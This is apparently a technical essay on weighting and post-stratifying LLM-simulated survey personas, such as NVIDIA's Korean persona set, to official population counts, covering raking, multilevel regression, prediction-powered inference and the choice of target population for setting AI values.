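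On the Italian benchmark, Degli Esposti's maximum entropy program took about 35 minutes for 100,000 profiles, compared with half a minute for raking, and it still missed the published shares by about 3 per cent on average. Maximum entropy also gives every combination of values some probability, so it can generate impossible people, such as a teenage pensioner, unless the developer rules them out.

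Fitting simulated citizens to census tables also can't supply associations that no table contains. Degli Esposti withheld three tables, each linking three attributes, and checked whether the methods could reproduce them from the rest. Average errors ranged from 17 to 35 per cent for maximum entropy and 14 to 35 per cent for raking.

### When does a developer still need weights?

Haziza and Beaumont divide the weighting of human surveys into three main stages. Statisticians first weight each person in the sample by the inverse of their chance of selection, then adjust for people who did not respond, and finally adjust the weights to match known population totals. Nonresponse is a growing problem, and Arletti and colleagues report that the response rate in the European Social Survey fell from 60 per cent in 2004 to 40 per cent in 2024. They also report that a convenient online interview costs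 about 10 dollars and a face-to-face one 192 dollars, which makes it expensive to go back to people who did not respond.

A developer controls each persona's chance of selection, and personas do not refuse to take part. If the language model declines to answer a question, the developer can ask again, although nonresponse would still be a problem if the model kept declining for one kind of persona. The developer can also create as many personas as needed in any demographic cell. Drawing the right number of personas from each cell and counting them equally is therefore usually simpler than correcting the wrong numbers with weights.

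Filling a cell still requires information about the people in it. If the microdata contain no young rural residents, the developer must get plausible occupations, incomes and households for them from another source. Copying these from young city dwellers would produce rural personas with urban lives, and the problem would be easy to miss because the cell would meet its quota.

Weights remain useful when the set of personas is fixed. A developer may download a published file, such as the Korean one, whose proportions no longer match the latest official count. Weighting can correct the proportions without discarding any personas. It also helps with personas that are expensive to make, such as those based on long interviews with real people, because a developer can't produce more on demand.

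A developer may also deliberately draw too many personas from a small group and correct the shares with weights. A group with 1 per cent of the population would have 10 personas in a panel of 1,000, too few to estimate its views. The developer can instead draw 100 personas from the group, give each a weight of 0.1, and give each of the other 900 a weight of 1.1. The small group then has ten times as many answers, while the effective sample size for the whole population falls only from 1,000 to 917.

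Finally, weights let a developer use one panel for several populations. In the carbon-tax example, the estimate was 58 per cent for a country where young city dwellers were a fifth of adults. For a country where they are two fifths, the same answers give 66 per cent, without running the language model again. The second estimate is correct only if people in the same cell would answer alike in both countries. Otherwise the second country needs its own personas.

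## What can multilevel regression add?

Multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP), the alternative to merging thin cells, dates from a 1997 paper by Gelman and Little. It is now the default method for estimating opinion below the national level, according to *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (Kim, 2026). A developer can apply it to simulated answers, human answers, or a mixture.

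### The two stages

In the first stage, the researcher fits one model to the answers from all cells at once:

logit θ_j = β + Σ α_k

Here θ_j is the share of cell j that would choose an option, and the logit is the logarithm of the odds, log(θ / (1 − θ)). Working with log-odds keeps every estimated share between 0 and 1. β is the overall level, and the sum contains one effect α_k for each group the cell belongs to, such as its age group and its province. If β is 0.2, the effect of being young is 0.5 and the effect of living in the countryside is −0.3, then young rural people have log-odds of 0.4, or a share of 0.60.

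The model is multilevel because it treats effects of the same kind, such as all the province effects, as draws from a common distribution. This is usually a normal distribution centred on zero, with a spread estimated from the data. If provinces hardly differ, the estimated spread is small and the model pulls every province effect close to zero. If they differ a lot, it adjusts the effects very little. The 204 Korean cells in the previous section combine 2 sexes, 6 age groups and 17 provinces. The model therefore estimates an overall level and 25 group effects instead of the 204 separate averages that post-stratification needs.

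In the second stage, the researcher averages the cells by population size N_j:

estimate = Σ N_j θ_j / Σ N_j

Multilevel regression replaces the raw averages in ordinary post-stratification with model estimates. A cell with no respondents still gets an estimate, based on the effects of the groups it belongs to.

Statisticians call the pull towards a common level partial pooling. Its size is easiest to see in a simplified model that has no groups and works directly with shares. The estimate for a cell is then a weighted average of the cell's own mean ȳ_j and the overall mean m:

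θ_j = w ȳ_j + (1 − w) m, with w = n / (n + σ²/τ²)

where n is the number of personas in the cell, σ² is the variance of individual answers, and τ² is the variance of the true shares between cells. Suppose that five of the six personas in a cell choose the carbon tax, a share of 0.83, while the overall mean is 0.55. If the answer variance is 0.25 and the between-cell variance is 0.01, their ratio is 25, so the overall mean counts as much as 25 extra personas. The cell's own mean gets a weight of 6/31, or 0.19, and the estimate is 0.60. With 60 personas and the same cell mean it would be 0.75, and with 600 it would be 0.82.

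Pooling reduces the typical error for a six-persona cell from 0.20 to 0.09, but it is least accurate in unusual cells. If the true share in this cell is 0.83, pooling creates an error of 0.23. Group effects reduce this problem because they pull a cell towards similar cells rather than towards the whole population. In a 2013 comparison across 89 issues, which Kim cites, MRP's advantage depended on strong predictors and an adequate sample.

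With human surveys, MRP also assumes that participants and nonparticipants with the same recorded traits would answer alike. *Post-stratified importance sampling* (2026) calls this assumption untestable. Some other methods also model who takes part, and stay correct if either that model or the model of the answers is right. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) notes that researchers have not shown MRP to have this property. With personas, the larger worry is whether the personas in a cell answer like the real people in that cell, and fitting MRP to the personas' answers does nothing to ensure that they do.

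### Smoothing the personas' own answers

The most direct use of MRP is to fit it to the personas' answers, which steadies the estimates for cells with few personas. This saves little money, because in the example pooling improves the estimates only as much as adding 25 personas per cell would. Across 204 cells and the 12,746 questions that Mazeika and colleagues asked, 25 more personas per cell would mean 65 million more answers. Wang, Khoo and Wang (2026), in *Prompts to Proxies*, paid about $0.80 per survey to put roughly 100 questions to as many as 300 simulated people, using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. At a similar rate, the 65 million answers would cost about $2,000. A developer who uses a much more expensive model might still prefer to use MRP.

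Smoothing also doesn't remove errors that all the cells share. Suppose the language model overstates support for the carbon tax by 10 percentage points in every cell. The overall mean towards which MRP pulls the cell means is then also 10 points too high, so the smoothed cell estimates and the national estimate remain 10 points too high.

Shared errors are common. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) had six language models answer 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries, and compared the results with real surveys. All six models shared 58 per cent of the variance in the errors, and 65 per cent of that shared part was the same in every country. If the countries are the cells, about 38 per cent of the error variance would remain after averaging over the models and pooling over the cells. Kim reports a more direct test by Gordon and colleagues (2026), who put simulated respondents through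 the same MRP procedure as a human sample. Post-stratification did not change the remaining error in the distribution of answers.

### Adding the personas to a model of human answers

MRP is more useful for human answers, which are expensive. Kim tested this with a Korean survey of 8,675 people, using answers from 50 to 800 of them to estimate how many people in each of 14 sex-and-age cells use services such as YouTube and messaging apps. With 100 respondents, MRP was about as accurate as separate cell averages were with 384.

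The test also included simulated answers from two language models, Google's Gemini and the Korean model EXAONE, playing personas. In Kim's hardest condition, one cell was removed from the human sample and each method was used to estimate it. With 50 respondents in the other cells, the average errors were as follows.

| Method | Error in the missing cell (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| EXAONE answers as a starting value for each cell | 14.4 |
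| MRP on human answers alone | 11.1 |
| MRP with EXAONE answers as a predictor | 10.3 |
| A more elaborate MRP on human answers alone | 9.9 |
| EXAONE answers minus their estimated bias | 9.5 |
| MRP with Gemini answers as a predictor | 8.3 |

The starting-value method did worst because it does not use answers from other cells to correct the estimate for the missing cell. It is partial pooling with the simulated share in place of the overall mean m. When a cell has no human answers, n is zero and the estimate stays at the simulated share. With 800 respondents, the error was still 14.4 points.

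To use the simulated shares as a predictor, Kim added a term to the MRP equation:

logit θ_j = β + Σ α_k + γ (s_j − s̄)

Here s_j is the log-odds of the simulated share in cell j, and s̄ is the mean of s_j over all cells. The model estimates γ from the cells with human answers. If the simulated differences between cells don't match the human ones, γ falls towards zero and the method becomes ordinary MRP. An error that shifts the log-odds by the same amount in every cell has no effect, because the equation subtracts the mean.

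The Gemini predictor's advantage over ordinary MRP shrank from 2.8 points with 50 respondents to 0.9 with 800. Kim designed this method after seeing the main results, so it needs a fresh test. The questions also concerned media habits, which may be more closely related to age than policy opinions are. The method also understated uncertainty, as its 95 per cent intervals contained the true share only 80 to 89 per cent of the time.

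For a national average, a simpler method is prediction-powered inference, which sociologists also call the mixed subjects design. The researcher has a model f predict the answers of everyone in a large file of profiles, and also of the people in a smaller human survey, whose real answers reveal the prediction error:

estimate = (1/N) Σ f(X_j) + (1/n) Σ (Y_i − f(X_i))

The first term is the average prediction over the N profiles in the large file. The second is the average of real minus predicted answers among the n respondents. If f is 10 points too high on average, the first term is 10 points too high and the second is 10 points too low, so the bias cancels.

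This requires the file and the survey to represent the same population. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) adds that when both the profiles and the answers are synthetic, researchers must also validate the make-up of the simulated population.

Prediction-powered inference gives a more precise estimate than the survey alone only if the predictions are good. If they explain a share R² of the variance in the answers, the effective sample size is about n / (1 − R²), so with an R² of 0.10, 1,000 interviews give about the same precision as 1,111 would alone. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, Wei and Zhu (2026) measured the gain for 83 outcomes from two US surveys, with more than three million census-survey records as the large file. Statistical models trained on human answers raised the effective sample size by about 7 to 12 per cent on average,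 and the best language models by less than 3 per cent.

Language models do better relative to statistical models when human training data are scarce. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini predicted self-rated health about as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 people. Many of the comparisons in a target utility, such as one between a kayak and an interest-rate rise, have probably never appeared in a survey, so there would be no human data to train a statistical model on.

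Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tried the method with only 100 human answers per question. They simulated respondents in four ways, which without correction missed the true averages by 35 to 86 per cent, averaged over three questions. Correction reduced this error to 3 to 5 per cent. They multiplied the predictions by a factor λ, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. The average λ ranged from 0.05 to 0.3 across the three questions, so the corrected estimates relied mostly on the 100 people, and the effective sample size rose by only 1 to 7 per cent on average. With λ fixed at 1, the effective sample size fell by about a third or more.

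A correction for the whole population can increase the error for a particular group. On a question about diet, Krsteski and colleagues' correction reduced the error for six of the seven groups they examined but raised it for women from 4.6 to 7.3 per cent. They also tested different ways to divide 1,000 human answers between fine-tuning the language model and correcting its output, and the error was lowest with 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) points out that no fixed number of human answers is enough in every case, because the number needed depends on factors such as how much the answers vary and how concentrated the weights are.

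### Correcting cells that nobody surveyed

A developer may have human answers from some countries or groups and want to use them to correct the simulated answers for others. Zerhoudi tested this by averaging the simulation error on each question over seven countries and subtracting that average from the simulated answers for five more. The average error in those five fell from 0.194 to 0.129. When Zerhoudi swapped the corrections between questions, the error typically rose to 0.246, so a developer needs human answers to the same question. The correction reduced the error by 0.123 for the third of questions where the error varied least between countries, and by 0.019 for the third where it varied most.

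Estimating the correction adds noise, so the correction reduces error only if the bias is larger than that noise. In Kim's test, the simulated panel was heavily biased, and correcting it with 50 respondents cut the error in a missing cell by almost five points. Kim also used 100 respondents to correct the previous year's survey, which was already accurate, and the error rose from 3.7 to 5.6 points.

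The result also depends on whether the developer corrects each cell or only the national average. *Correcting for Differential Nonresponse Using Past Election Data* (2026) explains that in human polls the two corrections can give different results because the logit is nonlinear. Suppose two equally large cells have simulated shares of 0.5 and 0.9, both too high by one unit of log-odds. Correcting each cell gives 0.27 and 0.77, which average 0.52. Correcting only the average of 0.7 gives 0.46. The developer should correct each cell if the error arises at that level.

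The best of these uses is probably to add simulated answers as a predictor in a model of human ones. This removes a shared error, as a fixed correction does, and also uses the human data to estimate how much weight the simulated differences between cells should get. A fixed correction is still useful when human answers cover too few cells to estimate γ. Smoothing the simulated answers alone mainly saves computation.

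### From single questions to pairs of outcomes

All the methods that use human answers need them for the question at hand, which seems impractical for thousands of comparisons. But the comparisons share outcomes, and the researcher can model the outcomes instead of the questions. Each outcome x gets a score in each cell j, and the difference between two scores determines the vote:

u_j(x) = μ(x) + Σ α_k(x)

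P_j(x over y) = Φ( u_j(x) − u_j(y) )

Here μ(x) is the overall score of outcome x, and α_k(x) is how much higher or lower group k rates it. The model pulls these group effects towards zero, as before. Scores are in units of the combined spread from Thurstone's model. A vote between the carbon tax and a rate rise now provides information about every other question that involves either.

With 373 outcomes and 25 groups, the researcher has to estimate about 9,700 numbers, compared with 2.6 million if each of 12,746 questions needed a separate average in each of 204 cells. The 38,252 human votes from the earlier exercise on rules for an AI system would provide about three votes per question, but about 205 per outcome. Under the same best-case assumptions as for the simulated assembly, 205 votes would determine an outcome's score to within about 0.09 combined spreads.

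The personas' votes can again serve as a predictor. The researcher fits a score v_j(x) to the votes of the personas in each cell and adds γ v_j(x) to the equation for u_j(x). If the language model overrates the carbon tax in every cell, the human votes correct this through μ(x), and the correction applies to every comparison that includes the tax. This approach works only if one score per outcome describes both human and simulated choices well.

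To get the population's vote, the researcher should average the cells' probabilities rather than their scores. Suppose there are two equally large cells. One is evenly split, and the other prefers the carbon tax by two combined spreads, which means 98 per cent support within that cell. Support across the population is then 74 per cent. Averaging the scores first would give a difference of one combined spread and put support at 84 per cent.

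Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, combined human and simulated votes on pairs of policies. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between policies from a list of 67, taken from the programmes of the two main candidates. The researchers calculated each policy's win rate, the share of its comparisons that it won. They then fine-tuned language models on a random sample of the volunteers and used the models to predict the choices of some of the other volunteers from traits such as age, education and political orientation.

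A 5 per cent sample, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30 per cent of the variation in the win rates among all 267. Adding the predicted votes raised this to about 75 per cent. With a 25 per cent sample, adding them raised it by 7 to 10 percentage points.

The gain is large partly because the benchmark is weak. Thirteen people supply only about 13 comparisons per policy, so their raw win rates are very noisy, and a statistical model such as MRP might also have improved on them. The choice of demographic traits in the prompt made little difference, which suggests that the language models mainly learned which policies were popular with everyone. The models predicted the answers of liberal and college-educated volunteers more accurately than those of others. The study also treats the 267 volunteers as the whole population, so it does not show how well the method would estimate opinion in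 Brazil. Its models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, are now several generations old.

### Whose answers count?

Post-stratification and raking give every persona a visible weight. MRP does not, so a reader can't see directly whose answers produced the estimate. Two papers from 2026 recover weights by calculating how much the estimate would change if one person's answer changed slightly:

w_i = n × ∂(estimate) / ∂y_i

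where y_i is the answer of person i and n is the number of people. For a linear model with fixed amounts of pooling, these weights reproduce the estimate exactly. For a logistic model they are accurate only near the answers that people actually gave. Giordano, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*, show how to compute them from the output of standard MRP software. Lee (2026), in *Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference*, derives a formula for ordinary logistic regression, which has no multilevel part. In that formula, people with the same recorded traits always get the same weight.

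Pooling can sharply reduce the influence of a small group. Suppose a cell has 5 per cent of the population but only 6 of the 1,000 personas. Post-stratification would give each of the six a weight of 8.3. With the pooling from the earlier example, their answers determine only 19 per cent of the cell's estimate, and each has a weight of about 1.7. The answers of the other 994 personas largely determine the rest. A developer who wants a small group's own views in the target should therefore draw more personas from it.

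Giordano and colleagues applied their weights to a survey on whether women keep their surname when they marry. Of the 4,364 respondents, recruited on Twitter, 46 per cent had kept their names. MRP adjusted this to 29 per cent for the United States, and raking adjusted it to 26 per cent. Some raking weights exceeded 30, which made the raked estimate noisier. MRP matched the population well on each trait separately but poorly on the combination of education and decade of marriage. Raking matched that combination too, although the researchers had not made it a target.

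Many of the MRP weights were negative, so an extra "yes" from some women would have lowered the estimate. This can happen whenever a model extrapolates. Suppose a survey has three respondents, aged 30, 40 and 50, and a researcher fits a straight line to predict the answer at age 60. The three answers get weights of −0.67, 0.33 and 1.33. A "yes" from the 30-year-old makes support appear to rise less steeply with age, which lowers the prediction for 60-year-olds.

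Negative weights are acceptable for estimating an unknown share. They are harder to defend if the developer presents the exercise as a vote, because citizens with negative weights would move the result away from their own choice. The weights also depend on the answers, so under a logistic model the same persona can have more influence on one question than on another.

### Weights without demographics

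Wang and colleagues choose weights without using any demographic data about the population. They first generate up to 300 simulated people, whom they call agents, from a list of attributes such as political ideology and cognitive biases, and favour the kinds of agent that produce varied answers. They then look for weights w_j that make the agents' combined answers match published survey results, by minimising

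Σ ( r_ik − Σ_j w_j d_j,ik )² + penalty

where r_ik is the share of real respondents who chose option k on question i, and d_j,ik is 1 if agent j chose that option and 0 otherwise. The penalty pushes many weights to zero and leaves a small set of agents. The method resembles raking, with totals of answers in place of totals for age or place.

They tested the method on 14 US surveys by the Pew Research Center, fitting the weights on most of the questions and predicting the answers to the rest. The mean squared error was 0.014, or a typical error of about 12 percentage points per answer option. Personas from US census data, weighted the same way, had an error of 0.029, or about 17 points. On one survey, replacing the fitted weights with a simple average of the agents raised the typical error from 10 to 16 points.

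These weights no longer describe a population as census weights do. An agent with a weight of 0.08 doesn't stand for 8 per cent of adults, and the weights don't show how much influence women or rural people have. Wang and colleagues also show that more than one weighted set of agents can fit the same results. Two such sets could disagree about a new question, and the published surveys couldn't be used to choose between them. The held-out questions came from the same surveys as the training questions, so the test provides little evidence of how the method would perform on unfamiliar topics.

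The method was less accurate for Hong Kong, with an error of 0.024 on questions from the World Values Survey, compared with 0.015 for the United States. The average error fell when the researchers reweighted the agents they had generated for the United States to fit the Hong Kong results. But the agents generated for Hong Kong were more accurate on the questions where the two populations differed most.

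## Which official count should the population match?

The methods in the previous two sections take the official figures as given. But one country may publish several population counts, which differ in their date, whom they include and where they count each person, so a developer who wants to match "the census" has to pick one.

Song and Hong tested how much this choice matters for Nemotron-Personas-Korea, the set of one million Korean personas mentioned earlier, which NVIDIA released in April 2026. Across the same 204 combinations of sex, age group and province, the personas were 1.81 percentage points off the government's resident register for April 2026, but only 0.56 points off the 2024 census of Korean nationals.

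### What the distance means

Both figures are total variation distances, which add up the differences in every cell and halve the result:

TVD = ½ Σ |q_g − p_g|

Here q_g is the share of personas in cell g and p_g is the official share. In the earlier example of age and residence, a panel had 40, 10, 30 and 20 per cent of its members in four cells, while the census had 20, 20, 40 and 20 per cent. The differences are +20, −10, −10 and 0 points. Their absolute values sum to 40, and the distance is half that, or 20 points.

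Both sets of shares add up to 100 per cent, so the total excess in the cells that are too large equals the total shortfall in the others. That amount is the total variation distance. The error for any subgroup made up of whole cells is the sum of the signed differences in those cells. It is largest, and equals the distance, when the subgroup contains every cell that is too large and none that is too small. In the example, this subgroup is young city dwellers, whose share is 20 points too high. The share of young people as a whole is only 10 points too high, because the panel has too few young rural people.

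A distance of 1.81 points therefore means that the share of any combination of the 204 Korean cells is off by at most 1.81 points. A vote share would also be off by at most that much if the personas in each cell answered like the real people in it, a condition Song and Hong did not test. They compare the figure to the margin of error of a random survey of about 2,900 people. Unlike a survey's margin of error, however, the 1.81 points would not shrink if more personas were added in the same proportions.

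The limit applies only to subgroups defined by the compared variables. The distance also depends on how finely the researcher divides the population, since splitting cells can raise the distance but never lower it. The distance from the April 2026 register was 2.65 points with five-year age groups and 4.21 points with single years of age. Part of the increase comes from random variation in small cells.

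### The date of the count

Song and Hong compared the personas with the register for 19 different months between April 2023 and April 2026. The distance ranged from 0.75 to 2.22 points and was smallest in January and February 2025. Between January 2025 and April 2026, the register changed by 1.60 points, more than twice the smallest distance.

Much of this change was due to ageing. Over those 15 months, the share of adults aged 70 and over rose from 15.2 to 16.3 per cent, while the share aged 19 to 29 fell from 14.5 to 13.7 per cent. The personas match the earlier register almost exactly, with 15.2 per cent aged 70 or over. A developer who compared them only with the April 2026 register might wrongly conclude that NVIDIA's method produces too few old people.

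The match with the 2024 census of nationals is about as close as a random sample would produce. In 95 per cent of random samples of a million people from that census, the distance would fall between 0.45 and 0.57 points. NVIDIA may have used this census or something close to it, although Song and Hong warn that they compared only a few candidates. They report that NVIDIA's documentation names the Korean Statistical Information Service as a source without identifying the tables, their dates or the population they cover. Hugging Face's *How to Ground a Korean AI Agent in Real Demographics* (2026) gives only a date range, "2020–2026 releases".

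Raking to the April 2026 register cut the distance from 1.81 to 0.73 points, and post-stratification removed it. But the corrected target will also go out of date, as the census of nationals moved by 1.27 points between 2024 and 2025 alone. Reweighting the old answers to a new count takes little work, but a model trained on the old target will continue to reflect it until the developer retrains the model.

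Some persona sets use much older figures. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-India-Extended*, the Indian personas follow the 2011 census. Telangana became a state only in 2014, so NVIDIA had to reconstruct the state's statistics from the districts that formed it. Someone who was 18 in 2011 is about 33 in 2026.

### Whose values belong in the count?

The three Korean counts that Song and Hong compared define the population differently.

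| Count | Place of counting | Citizens abroad | Foreign residents | Aged 19 and over, autumn 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident register | Registered address | In | Out | 43.9 million |
| Census, nationals | Usual residence | Out | Out | 42.6 million |
| Census, all residents | Usual residence | Out | In, after three months | 44.6 million |

The rules require Korean election pollsters to weight their samples to the electorate, and they use the register to do so. When they leave out people who cannot vote, they are not judging whether those people's views matter. A developer who uses a simulated public to choose an AI system's values has no electoral roll to determine whom to include, and so needs some other reason to leave a group out.

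Foreign residents make up 4.3 per cent of adults in the 2024 census of all residents. They live under the country's laws and may use the same AI systems as their neighbours, which is a reason to count them. A developer who sees the constituency as a political community might instead limit it to citizens, or require more than three months' residence so that a short stay doesn't count as much as a lifetime in the country.

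If the personas are all Korean nationals, weighting them to the census of all residents only gives more weight to Koreans of the same sex, age and province as the missing foreign residents. The total variation distance can hide this omission. Across the 204 cells, the census of nationals and the census of all residents are 1.31 points apart. Adding nationality as a variable would raise the distance to 4.3 points, which is foreign residents' full share of the population.

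**Citizens abroad** account for most of the difference between the register and the census of nationals, about 1.25 million adults. They may have family and property at home and plan to return. A developer who defines the constituency by citizenship has no reason to drop them, but one who wants the views of people who live with a country's policies every day would leave them out.

The choice also matters when a developer combines figures from several countries. The combined population would include a Korean student in Boston twice if the Korean figures covered registered citizens and the American figures covered residents. It would omit the student if the Korean figures covered only nationals living in Korea and the American figures covered only US citizens.

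**The place of counting** affects people who live away from their registered address, such as a student who lives in Seoul but is registered with parents in the countryside. The student has one vote in a national target either way, but the address used determines which province's cell the student belongs to. If the developer includes province because local conditions shape opinion, usual residence is probably the better choice. Registered address is better for reproducing an electorate.

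**Children** appear in most population counts, but developers usually filter them out. The Korean personas start at 19, so they even leave out 18-year-olds, who can vote. Children have a strong claim to be included, since they will live longest with the results of today's choices. But young children may not understand a question about interest rates, and their preferences may change quickly. A developer could include teenagers, or have adult personas answer for younger children, though those answers would measure what adults want for children.

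Any count limited to private households excludes **prisoners**, along with people in barracks and nursing homes. A developer might exclude prisoners where the law denies them a vote, so that the synthetic public follows the country's own rules, but a government that imprisons its critics would then also remove their views from the AI system's values. Prisoners also have a direct interest in questions about punishment and policing. If a developer includes them, a count by usual residence may place them in the prison's town, where the other residents may have very different views.

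Documentation can leave these boundaries unclear. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-Singapore-Extended* (2026) describes the personas as "adult Singaporeans" in one place and refers to the "resident population" in another. A reader can't tell whether the personas include permanent residents or only citizens.

### Beyond age, sex and place

NVIDIA has published similar persona sets for seven countries. Meyer and Corneil describe how the company builds them in *Designing Nemotron-Personas*. A probabilistic graphical model, which links attributes through tables of probabilities, draws each person's age, sex, education, occupation and location. A language model then writes the person's cultural background, skills, goals and hobbies, followed by several short descriptions. NVIDIA calls the Korean file "7 million personas" because each of its million fictitious people has seven descriptions, so a developer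 who polled all seven million would poll each person seven times.

The links between attributes are only as accurate as the tables used to build them. *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity* (Bae, 2026) audited the Korean personas and confirmed that they closely match official figures on age, sex and province. But NVIDIA had assumed that sex, income, education and field of study affect occupation independently, and the combinations involving occupation were often wrong. Women made up 29 per cent of plant and machine operators in the file, compared with 10 per cent in official statistics, and 40 per cent of managers, compared with 19 per cent.

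To make this comparison, Bae had to sort 2,120 job titles into official classes. One overall measure of the link between sex and occupation passed or failed the audit's threshold depending on how he sorted them. The excess of women among managers and machine operators appeared either way.

The personas were less accurate on military service. Only 1.1 per cent of male personas aged 19 to 25 were on active duty, while Bae estimates the true share at 26 to 29 per cent for men aged 19 to 22. A simulated vote on conscription would therefore include hardly any conscripts, and weighting by sex, age and province would not correct this.

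The assumptions differ between countries. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-USA-Extended* (2025), occupation does not depend on zip code once education, age and sex are known, so a 45-year-old man who left school at 18 is as likely to be a farmer in Manhattan as in rural Iowa. *Nemotron-Personas-Japan-Extended* keeps a link between occupation and prefecture but treats occupation as independent of education among people of the same sex in the same prefecture.

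For values, the more serious gaps are in what officials don't record. NVIDIA lists neither party nor religion among the fields for the US personas. For Singapore, it lists religion but not party. For India, it lists religion as a field but also says it left religion out.

Developers have filled such gaps by assigning party with a coin toss, as in the simulated citizen assembly described earlier, or by taking it from political surveys. Surveys can supply religion too, but their figures have sampling error, and party support can change much faster than the age structure. The developer must also choose between party membership, current support and past vote. Election results provide official totals for past votes, though usually without a breakdown by age or sex.

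Moral outlook is harder to add because no standard count of it exists. NVIDIA gives its personas a personality instead. Meyer and Corneil describe drawing five scores for each persona, for traits such as openness and agreeableness, from a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. In their description, the scores do not depend on the persona's age, sex or country. Personality is also a poor substitute for moral views, because two equally agreeable people can disagree about abortion or the treatment of animals.

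The language model that writes the descriptions can fill in values that the data lack, and the model that later answers as the persona will treat these guesses as facts about the person. NVIDIA also instructs the writing model to avoid stereotypes. This may make the descriptions fairer, but it could remove some real differences between groups that a developer would want to keep when estimating what people value.

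A safer approach, suggested earlier for party, is to estimate from a survey how common each moral attitude is among each kind of person and assign attitudes with those probabilities. Where the survey already includes the question the developer wants answered, the developer should use the human answers directly in the target.

### What to disclose

Song and Hong recommend that providers of persona data disclose the source, reference date and population definition of the official statistics they use, as well as the structure of the joint cells and how those cells were filled. When the data is used to set AI values, the developer should also explain why it excluded each group, because a reader may accept the statistics and still object to the choice of public.

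The account of the joint cells should separate what the developer copied from a table, what a model estimated, and what a language model wrote. Bae proposes that dataset documentation list every independence assumption in machine-readable form and state whether anyone checked the resulting combinations. He also wants providers to flag simplified categories. The Korean file, for example, reduces six categories of military status to active or not active, so users can't tell reservists from men who never served.

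Other researchers also need to be able to repeat the draw. The public archive for *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) contains the dataset version, the random seeds used to select personas, the raw answers with failure rates for each group, and the weighting code. With files like these, a critic who prefers another official count can reweight the same answers and see whether the target changes.

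A developer using the Korean file might state that its target population is people aged 19 to 99 on the resident register of 30 April 2026, including citizens abroad and excluding foreign residents. The developer would add that the weights match the register's joint table of sex, age group and province, and that party comes from a named survey, with separate probabilities for each age group and province.

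## How far do weights move the target utility?

Suppose 80 per cent of the personas in one group and 30 per cent in another choose outcome X over outcome Y. If the groups count equally, X gets 55 per cent of the vote. If the first group's weight falls to 40 per cent, the vote is tied, and at 30 per cent X loses with 45 per cent of the vote, although no persona has changed its answer.

In general, if group g chooses an option at rate p_g and its weight changes by Δw_g, the target moves by

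Δp = Σ Δw_g p_g

The total weight that passes from some groups to others is the total variation distance d between the two sets of weights. The target moves furthest when all of it passes between the group that likes the option least and the group that likes it most, which gives a limit:

|Δp| ≤ d × (highest p_g − lowest p_g)

Changing the weights from 50 and 50 per cent to 30 and 70 per cent gives d = 0.2. The groups are 50 points apart, so the target can move by at most 10 points. It moves by the full 10 here, and it always reaches the limit when there are only two groups. With more groups, some of the changes usually offset each other, and the target moves by less than the limit.

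The choice between two sets of weights therefore matters only if the weights differ and the groups disagree. A developer can calculate d from official tables before polling anyone. For example, d was 1.6 points for the Korean resident register between January 2025 and April 2026. If the most and least favourable cells are 50 points apart, updating the weights moves the vote by at most 0.8 points. This could change the winner only if the vote stood between 49.2 and 50.8 per cent.

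The limit is less useful with hundreds of small cells, because a few of them will have extreme rates by chance. A second limit avoids this problem by using the typical difference between groups:

|Δp| ≤ √(1/f − 1) × s

Here f is the effective sample size after weighting, as a fraction of an equally weighted panel, and s is the standard deviation of the group rates. In the earlier example, post-stratification by age and residence reduced the effective sample size of 100 personas to 81, so the first factor is 0.48. If age and residence explain 2 per cent of the variance in an evenly split vote, s is 0.07 and weighting moves the vote by at most 3.4 points.

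Researchers disagree about how much demographic traits explain people's judgments. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Orlikowski and colleagues that used one demographic attribute at a time to group people who labelled toxic content. Their model predicted the labels no better than one without demographic information. The 2026 study used the same data with combinations of attributes and found that they contributed substantially. So weighting by age alone might barely move a target that weighting by age, sex and education together would move.

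### From vote shares to utility differences

The inverse of the normal function Φ converts a vote share into a utility difference. Shares of 55, 50 and 45 per cent become 0.13, 0 and −0.13 combined spreads, so the change of weights lowers X's relative utility by about 0.25 combined spreads.

The same shift in votes has a larger effect on utility when the vote is lopsided. A fall from 55 to 50 per cent lowers the utility difference by 0.13 spreads, while a fall from 95 to 90 per cent lowers it by 0.36. Each percentage point changes the utility difference by about 0.025 spreads near an even split and about 0.10 near 95 per cent.

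But large groups can't disagree much about an outcome that nearly everyone prefers. If two equal groups average 95 per cent support, neither can be below 90. Moving a tenth of the total weight from one to the other then shifts the vote by at most 1 point and the utility by about 0.1. If the overall vote were evenly split, the groups could be completely opposed, and the same change of weights could shift the vote by 10 points and the utility by 0.25.

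The exception is a small group that dissents strongly. If 5 per cent of the population vote against X and everyone else votes for it, X gets 95 per cent of the vote. Doubling the group's weight to 10 per cent reduces X's share to 90 per cent and the utility difference by 0.36. Lopsided votes are therefore the ones to check when a developer changes a minority's weight.

### Exchange rates

Small changes in utility can become large changes in an exchange rate, such as the one between lives in two countries. To calculate these rates, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a logarithmic curve to the utility of N units of each good X:

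U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

The slope a_X measures how strongly utility responds to the quantity, and b_X is the utility of a single unit. Goods for which the curve fitted poorly were dropped.

If two goods have the same slope a, one unit of X is worth exp((b_X − b_Y)/a) units of Y. A shift of δ in the utility difference multiplies this exchange rate by exp(δ/a), so a given shift has a larger effect when the slope is smaller.

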